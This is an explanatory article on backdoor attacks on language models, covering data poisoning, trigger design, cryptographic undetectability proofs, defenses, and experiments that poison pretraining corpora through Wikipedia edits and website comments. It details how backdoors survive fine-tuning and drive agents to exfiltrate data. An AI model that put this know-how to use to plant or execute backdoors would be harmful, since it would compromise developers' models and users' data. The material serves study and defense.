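# Backdoor attacks on large language models and the systems connected to them

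## What a backdoor in a language model is and what an attacker needs

A backdoor in a large language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase in the prompt, a date, a kind of file path or the length of the input. The behaviour itself, called the payload, can be anything the model can output, from a false answer to a command that another program runs. On all other inputs the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Attackers mostly plant backdoors by data poisoning, which means altering or adding training examples so that the trained model learns something they chose. Researchers first studied backdoors in image classifiers. The problem has become more serious as operators connect language models to files, email accounts and command lines.

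In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a mild backdoor that only lengthens answers. They trained open models to summarise documents, briefly or at length on request. In 2% of the training examples that asked for a brief summary, they put an innocent-looking phrase before the request and paired it with the long summary. The trained models gave short summaries when asked, but adding the phrase made summaries of legal cases six to seven times longer than the same model's usual short ones. The longer summaries were still accurate. The phrase is the trigger and the extra length is the payload. The harm is a larger bill, since providers charge for generated text. In models trained on the untampered data, the phrase changed summary length by less than 7%, so its wording alone does not explain the effect.

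Some writers use "trojan" to mean much the same thing. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, add that the trigger has to be rare in normal use, or people will get suspicious. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models*, list triggers other than a word: a sentence structure, a writing style, a reference to a particular year, or several pieces spread over the turns of a conversation.

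### Learned behaviour, surrounding text and malicious code

People use the phrase "backdoored model" for two kinds of tampering that need different remedies. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model as weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those numbers into output. An attacker can tamper with either. A backdoor in the weights is a conditional rule that the model learned in training, so inspecting the code won't reveal it. A software implant is conventional malware inside a model file, package or tool. It can run as soon as someone loads the model, and it doesn't depend on a trigger phrase or on anything the model learned.

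A third option is to edit the text that almost always accompanies a user's message to a deployed model, leaving the weights and code unchanged. The application adds a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), formats the conversation with a chat template, and may insert retrieved documents or notes from earlier sessions. An attacker who can edit any of this text can write the conditional rule in plain language, and a clean model may then follow it. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks of this kind on system prompts and on the instructions that turn a general model into a custom chatbot. *ElasticBack* (2026) extends the idea to skills, which are instruction files for agents (models connected to tools). An agent reads a skill when a task seems to call for it, so one altered skill can redirect every agent that adopts it.

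A poisoned system prompt is still a backdoor, because the behaviour it causes is hidden and conditional. Replacing the weights with a clean copy removes a learned rule but leaves the poisoned prompt in place. A malware scan may find an implant but will miss poisoned weights, because the weights file may contain nothing but numbers.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two other attacks also make a model do what its operator did not want. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack in which the main user writes a prompt to get around restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in a web page, document or message that the model will later read. This can work because applications feed data and instructions to the model through the same channel, so the model may follow instructions in text it was only meant to process.

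Both attacks work on a model that nobody has tampered with, so the attacker's text has to contain the instruction in some form. A backdoor trigger can be meaningless, because the attacker put the instruction in the weights (or the system prompt) earlier and the trigger only activates it. A filter that checks incoming documents for suspicious commands may therefore have nothing to detect.

Backdoors can overlap with jailbreaks and injections. Poisoned training data can create a phrase that switches off a model's refusals for anybody who types it, so the backdoor serves as a jailbreak. A backdoor's trigger can also sit in a web page, the usual place for an injection. A useful test in doubtful cases is to give the same input to a clean copy of the model inside the same application. If the bad behaviour goes away, the weights were at fault; otherwise, the cause is in the input or the text around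 the model. Li and colleagues used clean control models for this purpose in the summary experiment.

### From road signs to language models

The idea came from computer vision. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considered customers who pay someone else to train a neural network, or who download one and adapt it. It showed that a dishonest trainer could supply a network that passes the customer's accuracy check but fails on inputs with a particular mark. In the best-known case, the mark was a sticker on a road sign. The network read more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs stayed within about three percentage points of that of a network without the backdoor. When the researchers photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

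Retraining on clean data did not remove the backdoor. After Gu and colleagues adapted the poisoned network to Swedish traffic signs, it scored 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on marked ones. A network adapted from an unpoisoned one lost only 2.5 points when the mark appeared.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) extended the attack to text in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*. By then it was common to download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) for one job. They altered the downloadable weights so that, even after the victim's own fine-tuning, a few rare words would make the model classify a negative review as positive or let spam past a filter. The payload was still only a label, but models that generate text gave attackers far more options, such as false facts, failures to refuse, or obedience to the wrong instruction. With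 agents the payload became an action, a change that *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a move from manipulating outputs to manipulating what agents do.

### A model's life and the openings in it

Several organisations usually contribute to one language model. In pretraining, a developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, and trains a network to predict what comes next. Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get it into that collection. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant or agent by showing it good answers and using human comparisons between answers to reward better ones. Post-training data is much smaller in volume, and its exposure to attackers may differ between developers. Liu and colleagues worry about it because much of it comes from crowds of contributors, while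 *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) assumes it is usually private and safe, and therefore studies pretraining instead.

After training, the developer saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) and either publishes it or offers the model as a service. Other people adapt published checkpoints, often with an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. Finally, an operator puts the model into an application and may connect it to tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats each of these stages as a security boundary and points out that a defender learns little from the word "poisoning" without knowing what the attacker poisoned. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by whether the attacker retrains all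 the parameters, a small part of them, or none.

| Point in the model's life | What the attacker must control | What the attacker must know | Who can later supply the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Some public documents that the developer will collect | Which sources the developer is likely to use, and what sort of behaviour later training will leave intact | The attacker or an ally at the prompt, an honest user by accident, or a page that the model reads |
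| Post-training | Some of the example answers, human comparisons or recorded agent tasks | The format of the data and the kind of task, but not the weights or training settings | A user of the finished assistant, in league with the attacker or not; for an agent, also a file or page it meets |
| Outsourced training | The whole training run and the weights that come back | The design the customer ordered and roughly what accuracy the customer will accept | Anyone who can mark an input, for instance with a sticker on a road sign |
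| Publication and adaptation | A checkpoint or adapter, and a place from which people will download it | Something about the victim's later task, at least from a similar dataset | Whoever submits text to the victim's system, such as a sender of spam |
| Assembly of the application | The system prompt, chat template, document store or a skill file | How the application puts together the model's input | A user whose request fits the condition, or a document that the application fetches |
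| Operation as an agent | Only a page, file or message that the agent will read | That a backdoor already exists, and what sets it off | The attacker, by way of that page, file or message |

An attacker can succeed without full knowledge of the victim's data or training. Kurita and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the victim's training settings. They tested the attack with the victim's actual dataset and with only a public dataset from a related field. Both versions worked, although whether the second did depended on the method. In *BadNets*, the outsourced trainer never sees the data the customer will use to test the network.

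The requirement in the last column is easy to overlook and is probably the harder half of many attacks. A poisoned document is useless to the attacker unless the trigger later reaches the finished model, possibly years afterwards and inside an organisation the attacker cannot enter. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks in which the user cooperates with the attacker from those in which an honest user sets off the backdoor by accident. A user might cooperate in an attack that disables refusals, because they want the forbidden answer, but not in one that targets them.

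Agents give attackers another way to deliver a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an early experiment, BadAgent, that used "active" triggers in the user's own input and "passive" triggers in the agent's environment, such as on a web page. An attacker without an account on the system can still get a passive trigger to the model by placing it on a page the agent is likely to visit.

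### How training stores a conditional rule

It may seem odd that a model can learn something harmful without getting worse at everything else. The reason is visible in the loss, the number that measures a model's errors and that training tries to make small. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training examples is poisoned. The average loss over the whole dataset is then

$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + p\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

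$\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average error on ordinary examples, measured against the right answers, and $L_{\text{poison}}$ is the average error on examples with the trigger, measured against the attacker's answers. An attacker who only contributes data doesn't need to write this formula down, because a developer who minimises the average error over the contaminated dataset is already minimising it.

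The two terms apply to different inputs, so a model can score well on both by doing the task normally when the trigger is absent and giving the payload when it is present. This works as long as the trigger almost never appears in the clean data. If the attacker picked a common word, thousands of clean examples would contain it next to normal answers, and the terms would conflict. Kurita and colleagues chose rare words partly for this reason, and partly because a common word would keep setting off the backdoor in unrelated text and reveal it.

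Gu and colleagues describe a backdoored network as if one network did the task, a second looked for the mark, and a switch picked between their answers. The attacker cannot add a second network, but a single large one has enough capacity to learn both jobs. In their test on handwritten digits, the poisoned network misclassified 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for the unpoisoned one, and gave the attacker's label to more than 99% of marked images. They also found filters in its first layer that responded specifically to the mark. Errors on clean images rose as they increased the share of poisoned images.

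Further training by a victim adds a complication. Let $L_{\text{FT}}$ be the loss that the victim minimises when fine-tuning, and $\eta$ the size of one training step. Kurita and colleagues work out that a single step changes the poisoned loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_{\text{FT}}(\theta)$$

Each gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which its loss rises fastest. When the two gradients point in opposing directions, the product is negative, the poisoned loss rises, and the backdoor weakens. When they are at right angles, the step barely changes the backdoor. A rare trigger word also helps the attacker, because the victim's data seldom contains it and so fine-tuning barely changes the numbers that represent it.

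Their experiments support this account. In one test, the attacker had only film reviews from a different dataset. Plain poisoning succeeded on 14.5% of triggered sentences after the victim's fine-tuning and cut clean accuracy to 83.1%. A version that penalised conflict between the gradients succeeded on 99.8% and kept clean accuracy at 92.7%. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) addresses the same obstacle by placing the backdoor in the first layers, which ordinary fine-tuning changes less than the higher ones.

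### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate is the share of triggered tests in which the payload appears, under a stated rule for counting attempts. Clean performance is how well the backdoored model does on inputs without the trigger. False activation is the share of those inputs on which the payload appears anyway. Each number needs a comparison with a clean model. For example, Kurita and colleagues put their trigger words into negative reviews and counted how many a model called positive. A clean model called 4.2% of them positive through ordinary error.

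In a hypothetical test, a tester gives a coding assistant 1,000 ordinary tasks and 200 tasks that contain the trigger, and runs each task once.

| Invented count | Clean control | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks solved, out of 1,000 | 825 | 820 |
| Ordinary tasks with the payload, out of 1,000 | 0 | 2 |
| Triggered tasks with the payload, out of 200 | 0 | 12 |

Clean performance is 82.0%, half a percentage point below the control, a gap that chance could easily produce. The false activation rate is 0.2%. The attack success rate is 6% (12 out of 200), which looks low.

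Now suppose the tester runs every triggered task 32 times and counts it as a success if the payload appears at least once. If each run has the same independent 6% chance, the success rate becomes $1-0.94^{32}$, about 86%, with the model unchanged. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports 92.7% for its strongest result under this kind of any-of-32 rule, so we can't tell from that figure how often a single attempt works. Which rule is fair depends on the attacker. The 86% is the relevant rate for an attacker who can easily retry, but the 6% matters more if they have only one chance at a well-watched system.

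If a backdoor falsely activates on 0.2% of ordinary requests, a service that handles 50,000 such requests a day would produce the payload about 100 times daily, and somebody would presumably notice. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 ordinary prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing the payload even once.

Real triggers are less exact than the definitions suggest. Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) was enough. This makes accidental activation more likely, but it also makes the trigger easier for a defender to find. Li and colleagues exploited this imprecision in a second version of their attack. They poisoned one ordinary way of asking for a short summary, and the effect spread to its synonyms, so honest users would set off the backdoor without meaning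 to.

### From output to system access

A language model by itself can only produce text. It can act on other systems through the software around it, often called a harness. The operator gives the harness a set of tools, each of which *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes as a named function with a fixed input format. To use a tool, the model outputs a structured message with the function's name and inputs. The harness checks that the message fits the format, runs the function, and adds the result to the model's input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished.

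A backdoor can make a model produce a correctly formatted tool call, which the harness will run like any other. The format check doesn't test who benefits from the call. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or break into the machine, because the agent acts with permissions that its operator granted earlier for legitimate work. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* notes that tool execution "delegates authority".

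Suppose a trigger makes a model output a command to download and run a program. In a chatbot with no tools, the command does harm only if a person copies it into a terminal. A coding agent with a terminal may execute it within seconds, with access to the source code and any credentials on the machine. The weights and the trigger are the same in both cases, so the danger of a backdoored model depends on what it is connected to. Tighter permissions can therefore reduce the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor.

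Researchers have demonstrated this step in several ways. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, triggered agents in BadAgent downloaded a trojan, clicked a malicious element on a page, or bought a product the attacker chose. Success rates exceeded 85%, but in the main experiments half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, far more than an outsider could expect to slip into a well-run project. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) trained an agent that, once triggered, used its memory tool to fetch stored information about the user and then sent it out in what looked like ordinary retrieval requests, relying only on tools that had legitimate uses.

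Tools make one part of the attacker's work harder. Unlike a false sentence, which is false in any application, a tool call has to match the available tools, and coding agents run in many different harnesses. *Kerkoporta* therefore describes the attack as needing a payload that adapts to the victim's harness. An attacker who poisons a model before it is published can only guess which harness that will be.

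The repeating cycle helps the attacker because whatever a triggered agent writes into a plan, a memory or a tool result can return as input at the next step. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) found that, in agents built on a GPT model, the trigger persisted through the workflow in about 44% of attacks that began in the planning stage, 60% of those that began in a tool and 78% of those that began in memory.

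## What mathematical proofs show about hidden backdoors

Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because nobody tries the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal, however cleverly the tester picks the inputs. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved that they are, but much of modern encryption relies on the same assumptions.

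In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the classifier approves it, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank holds the finished classifier and can test it as much as it likes.

### Signed inputs

A digital signature scheme uses two linked keys. The owner keeps the signing key secret and publishes the verification key. The owner can sign any message by using the signing key to compute a signature, which is a string of bits that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with the verification key can check the signature. Someone without the signing key cannot feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

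In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer takes an ordinary classifier and adds a signature checker that runs beside it. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. On practically every input the signature is invalid, and the output is the ordinary classifier's answer. If the signature is valid, the checker substitutes the answer the attacker wants. In a loan application, the signature could be encoded in the least significant digits of the numbers.

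In the proof, a tester can query both the original classifier and the backdoored one, and finds an input on which they disagree. That input must contain a valid signature, because the two classifiers agree on everything else. The tester has therefore forged a signature without the signing key. If forging signatures is infeasible, finding such an input is too. The only assumption is that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist, because cryptographers can build a signature scheme from any such function. The result applies to every kind of classifier. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help an outsider make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

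Further training may not help the bank. The same paper proves that a trainer can convert any network into one of similar size that computes the same function but that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot change. The new network is so redundant that altering any single weight leaves the output the same, so gradient descent has no information about which way to adjust the weights. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would see no improvement, which might make them suspicious.

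This guarantee of undetectability applies to a tester who sees only the model's answers. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that someone who inspects the weights can easily find the checker. The inspector still couldn't produce an input that triggers it, but would know not to use the model. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), which applies the construction to image classifiers, also reports that it adds considerable computing overhead and strictly requires query-only access. The theorem therefore matters most for models used through a provider's service, and much less for downloaded checkpoints.

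### Inspectors who can read the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result for an inspector who gets everything, including the weights and the training data. It covers a far narrower class of models. The main case is a network with one hidden layer that uses random Fourier features, a technique in which the trainer draws the first layer at random and then learns only how to combine its outputs:

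$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, the $g_i$ are random vectors, the $b_i$ are random offsets and the $w_i$ are the learned weights. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the results. An honest trainer draws the entries of each $g_i$ from a bell curve. The dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ from a distribution that looks the same but puts every $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5. To set off the backdoor, the attacker adds $k$ to the input. This shifts the angle inside each cosine by almost exactly a whole number of turns plus half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. All the terms reverse together, so the classifier gives the opposite answer.

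To detect the tampering, an inspector would have to distinguish these vectors from ordinary random ones, a problem cryptographers call continuous learning with errors. They have shown that it is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A second construction, for one-hidden-layer networks with a different activation function, relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

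The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. Even if a customer demanded proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the trainer could still insert the backdoor unless the customer also checked where the random numbers came from. However, the trigger is the same vector every time, so anyone who sees one input before and after the trigger is added can recover it by subtracting one version from the other.

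Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more serious weakness in the lattice-based construction of 2022. An outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the key produces, so the key gives the attacker no real advantage, even though the backdoor is hidden.

Their own construction does give one, and it works in deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix $A$ that compresses $n$ input numbers to a much smaller number $m$. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ and draws the rows of $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input then barely changes the output, so anyone who knows $z$ can make two very different inputs look almost identical to the model, for example to get a false match. Under lattice assumptions, no outsider can efficiently find a pair that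 comes nearly as close. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not reliably recognise a tampered model, because the probability distributions of the honest and tampered versions differ by only about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem also requires inputs that are bounded whole numbers, and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models do not meet the first condition, because they learn their first layer.

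Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, coded the lattice-based backdoor with standard Python libraries. On inputs of 64 numbers, their first version flipped 87% of predictions with the real key and 49% with a random one, which is about what chance would give. Stricter parameters raised the real key's rate to 99.8%. In the first version, the backdoored model's accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model, and six checks of weights and behaviour found no significant difference between the two.

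Six standard checks provide much weaker evidence than a theorem about every efficient test, and the theorem may not apply at this scale. Lattice problems become hard only as the dimensions grow. Collins and colleagues chose their sizes for convenience, and caution that their results don't show those sizes to be cryptographically meaningful. They showed that the mechanism is easy to build, but not how large a model must be to hide it securely.

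### Extending the proofs to language models

The 2022 proof for visible weights relies on hiding the backdoor in a known distribution of honest weights. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that this is a problem for pretrained models because their weights come from a long training process and their distribution has no known formula. The effect of a change in one layer also has to persist through all the other layers. The paper offers a construction for pretrained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that its proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model to which the trainer has added random noise, not with the clean model itself.

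Another approach is to obfuscate the whole network. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves that, if such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, a trainer who obfuscates a network after training can plant a backdoor that is undetectable to someone who reads the weights. The attack on ordinary networks hides its signal in the least significant bits of continuous inputs. Words have no such bits, so the attack on language models must carry the signal another way.

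Cryptographers have candidate methods of obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues judge them far from practical. They also note that the honest model in the comparison must be obfuscated too. The backdoored network is therefore indistinguishable from another obfuscated network, and a buyer who expected an ordinary one would have reason to be suspicious.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns's team compiled a cryptographic function into transformer modules and wrote these into the model's weights. No efficient tester can find an input that sets off the backdoor, even by reading the weights. The trigger therefore has the same protection in a language model as it has in the signature checker. The backdoor is not fully undetectable, because an inspector might still recognise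 that the model contains something foreign.

Draguns and colleagues deliberately wrote their condition into the weights, whereas a model trained on poisoned examples has to learn its backdoor. Ordinary training changes the weights in small steps, each of which lowers the average error. A signature check rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects any other wrong one, so training would probably have no gradual path towards such a check. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) likewise think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their own construction from obfuscated circuits. They find it much more plausible that a trained model could be obfuscated in an informal sense, because its workings are hard to interpret.

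### When a defender can catch the trigger

Christiano and colleagues also asked when defence is possible. In their setup, the defender sees the model together with one particular input and must decide whether that input is a trigger, rather than judge the model on its own.

They set this up as a game. The attacker first chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function $f$ from a known class, which labels every input 0 or 1. The trigger is then drawn at random from the distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with another function $f^*$ from the same class that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which pair it received. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would win too easily.

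If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $d$ is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The defence works by relearning. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, and uses them to predict the answer on the suspicious input. After many repetitions with fresh samples, a majority vote decides. If most predictions contradict the model's actual answer, the defender rejects the input.

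Suppose that $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one input in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs will include a changed one at most 20% of the time, and the vote still works with that many bad samples. Learning from 200,000 examples also gives an error of at most 0.5% on a random input. By the proof's bound, the defender then wins about 98.5% of the time. But large neural networks have very large VC dimensions, so for them the guarantee would cover only backdoors that change a tiny share of inputs. The general method also takes exponential time.

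The limit on computing time is therefore crucial for practical defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that if an algorithm can efficiently learn a class of functions from random examples, a defender can efficiently protect that class by the same relearning method. They also show that the converse is false by constructing an artificial class, in an idealised model of computation, that a defender can efficiently protect but no efficient algorithm can learn.

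For decision trees, a defence can work without any learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no questions to the input until it reaches an answer, called a leaf. When all inputs are equally likely, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. The original and backdoored trees disagree on very few inputs, so the trigger must reach a deep leaf in at least one of them. The attacker did not choose the trigger, so it is unlikely to reach a deep leaf in the original. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, for example, at most about 0.1% of inputs get 20 questions deep. The trigger therefore probably reaches a deep leaf in the backdoored tree, and the defender can reject any input that ends at an unusually deep leaf without running the tree on anything else.

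If one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can protect the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits. Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so an efficient defence that works for every possible network is probably impossible. The theorem does not rule out a defence for the networks that training produces.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to block a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, so that a small change to the input can't have a large effect. This works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that changes the input more.

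Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a stronger method for some tasks. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. Their introductory example is a program that adds numbers (with wrap-around, like hours on a clock) but gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ safely, the user picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels out $u$. If the errors are randomly distributed, all three steps are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many random choices of $u$ almost always gives the right sum. The user never needs to run the program on the original pair, for which an attacker might have planted a wrong answer.

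The same idea applies to models whose correct outputs lie close to a linear function of the input. Given an input that an attacker may have chosen, the defender draws two random points on a straight line through it, runs the model on both, and extrapolates to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this and takes the median. The points must be drawn carefully so that each looks like an ordinary random input, on which the model is usually right. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model would take more examples as that number rises. However, extrapolation magnifies errors. With $n$ input variables, the basic version guarantees an answer within $\delta$ of a clean model's answer only if the original model is accurate to within $\delta/20n$ on most inputs. The attacker can still control the answer within that margin of $\delta$.

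A similar method covers polynomial functions. For a class that includes shallow decision trees, the defender can rebuild an entire clean model. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which components matter, then estimates their sizes from trustworthy data. None of these methods needs access to the weights or assumes that the trainer is honest. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a small sample. The methods' security rests on the assumption that the task's correct answers have the required mathematical structure. Goldwasser and colleagues have no general account of which tasks have this structure, and nobody has shown that open-ended requests to a language model do. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

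### Whether detection is hopeless

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded in 2022 that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Searching for backdoors can still be worthwhile, because their theorems show only that a trainer can create some backdoors that no efficient test finds. The theorems don't show that attackers do this. Goldwasser and colleagues also observe that existing statistical defences suggest that backdoors made by data poisoning are probably detectable.

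There are good reasons to expect backdoors learned from poisoned data to be easier to find than those in the proofs. A signature fails if a single bit is wrong, so a searcher who comes close learns nothing, whereas Microsoft found that near misses often work for learned triggers. Ordinary poisoning also does nothing to disguise traces such as the filters in the *BadNets* network that detect the trigger mark. The theorems also assume that the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers used in training. Someone who can only put documents on the web has no obvious way to insert a signature checker.

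The theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors, so a clean scan can't prove that a model from an untrusted firm has none. Attackers may also be able to evade today's scanners with backdoors that haven't been proven undetectable. Eggen and colleagues planted backdoors in modern image classifiers by amplifying a direction that the network already used to separate two classes. None of the five defences they tried could neutralise the backdoor without ruining the model. They only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable, and another defence might work, but their results make it less likely that hard-to-find backdoors require unusual networks.

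The impossibility results also assume limits on what the defender can examine, and an operator may have records that the theorems leave out. Collins and colleagues note that repeated use of their backdoor adds the same vector to many unrelated inputs, a pattern that could show up in stored logs even if the model looks clean. In the obfuscated circuits that Christiano and colleagues use for their negative result, a defender who had the secret key from the construction could easily identify the trigger. A complete record of a model's training might help in a similar way, but Christiano and colleagues leave that question for further research.

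## Experiments that poison pretraining data

An attacker who can only publish text on the web must get that text into a developer's corpus, the collection of documents used for pretraining, and then rely on the developer's training to create the backdoor. Since 2024, several teams have pretrained models from scratch on poisoned corpora to find out how much poisoned text an attacker needs and whether the backdoor lasts until the model reaches its users.

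### How outside text enters a corpus

In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could tamper with sources that developers openly relied on. Some developers release a dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain whose registration has lapsed and put new text there. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia articles shortly before the site's regular snapshot, so that the edits stay in the copy developers download. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, cite Carlini's conservative estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. If Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of a corpus, that is a little under 0.3% of the corpus's text.

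Wikipedia is a much smaller part of some newer corpora. It supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open corpus, while 97% come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, therefore looked at comment sections on ordinary websites. Their attacker runs software that posts comments on as many sites as possible, without knowing which pages a crawler will collect. A comment enters the corpus only if the page accepts it, the software that extracts text from the page keeps it, and the page passes the developer's filters. They estimate the chance for a page in the crawl as

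$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

For the first factor, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found a comment system on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with their own short questions and answers, and the extraction software kept 71.9% of these. The last factor combines several filters. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, a test for English passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier accepted 47.1% of what was left.

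The attacker has no direct control over any of this. Site owners decide who may comment, the crawler's operator decides which pages to collect, and the model developer chooses the filters. These filters were not designed to detect poison. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the altered pages, so most of the rejections had little to do with the text Graf and colleagues inserted.

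At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus has to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think an attacker could do this with automated commenting. Most of those pages have no comment form, so by the same figures the attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments. The true number could be considerably higher. The researchers started from pages that Common Crawl had already collected, and for ethical reasons they didn't post anything on live sites, where spam protection might have blocked the comments. They also tested only one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use others.

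Buying advertising space on thousands of sites would fail to poison the data, because adverts usually load after the rest of the page and Common Crawl saves pages without waiting for them. Even when adverts did load, their main content didn't end up in the extracted text. Having a model rewrite web text before training would also remove some kinds of poison. In a test by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed meaningless text but preserved about two thirds of the false claims. The researchers suggest that developers could strip out comments, put less trust in pages with open comment forms, or compare successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added.

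### Poison that lasts through post-training

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data still affects a model after a developer turns it into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated chats between a user and an assistant. An attacker wouldn't know the victim's chat format, so the researchers copied the formats of five other models. They then post-trained each model on clean data, first on example answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers.

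One backdoor made the model produce meaningless text, a denial-of-service attack. After post-training, it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, and without the trigger the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose an operator's confidential instructions. In models above one billion parameters, it leaked more than a handwritten extraction attack did on clean models. Poisoning that instilled false facts and false product preferences needed no trigger and also survived post-training.

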